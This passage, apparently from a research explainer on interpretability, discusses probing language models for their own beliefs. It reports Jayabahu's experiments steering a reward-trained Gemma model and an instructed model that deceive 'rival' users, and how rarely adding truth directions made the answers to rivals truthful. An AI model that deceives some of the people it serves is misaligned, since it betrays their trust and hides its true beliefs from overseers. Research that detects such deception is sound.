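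A more informative test would vary the speaker. Suppose a researcher changes a feature that represents whether the model itself believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This should affect what the model writes for both an astronaut and a liar, since a liar has to know the truth to avoid it. Changing a feature for popular opinion should mostly affect what the model writes for speakers who share that opinion. The test would still have trouble distinguishing the model's own belief from a feature for expert opinion, which a model could also use when writing for many different speakers.

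Jayabahu's experiments also show that a direction can detect the truth very well but have little effect on the output. Adding the direction learned from both allies and rivals to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

The same kind of intervention had more effect in a model that was only instructed to deceive. Jayabahu found that when the flag was set to 1, the model told rivals the truth between 37% and 52% of the time with the direction learned from both kinds of user, and between 16% and 93% with the one learned from allies alone, depending on the size of the added vector. The allies-only direction influenced the answers more, even though it identified the truth less accurately. This doesn't show that the model uses that direction as a belief about the flag, because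 the intervention adds the same vector in every conversation and may simply make the answer "1" more likely.

A model may also have no beliefs of its own to find. Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this argument because a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some areas. But Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have no representations that meet their criteria for belief, in which case they think describing the models as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful. A model could then represent what many different people believe without any of those views being its own, and a user of an unsupervised probe would have to decide whose beliefs to look for.
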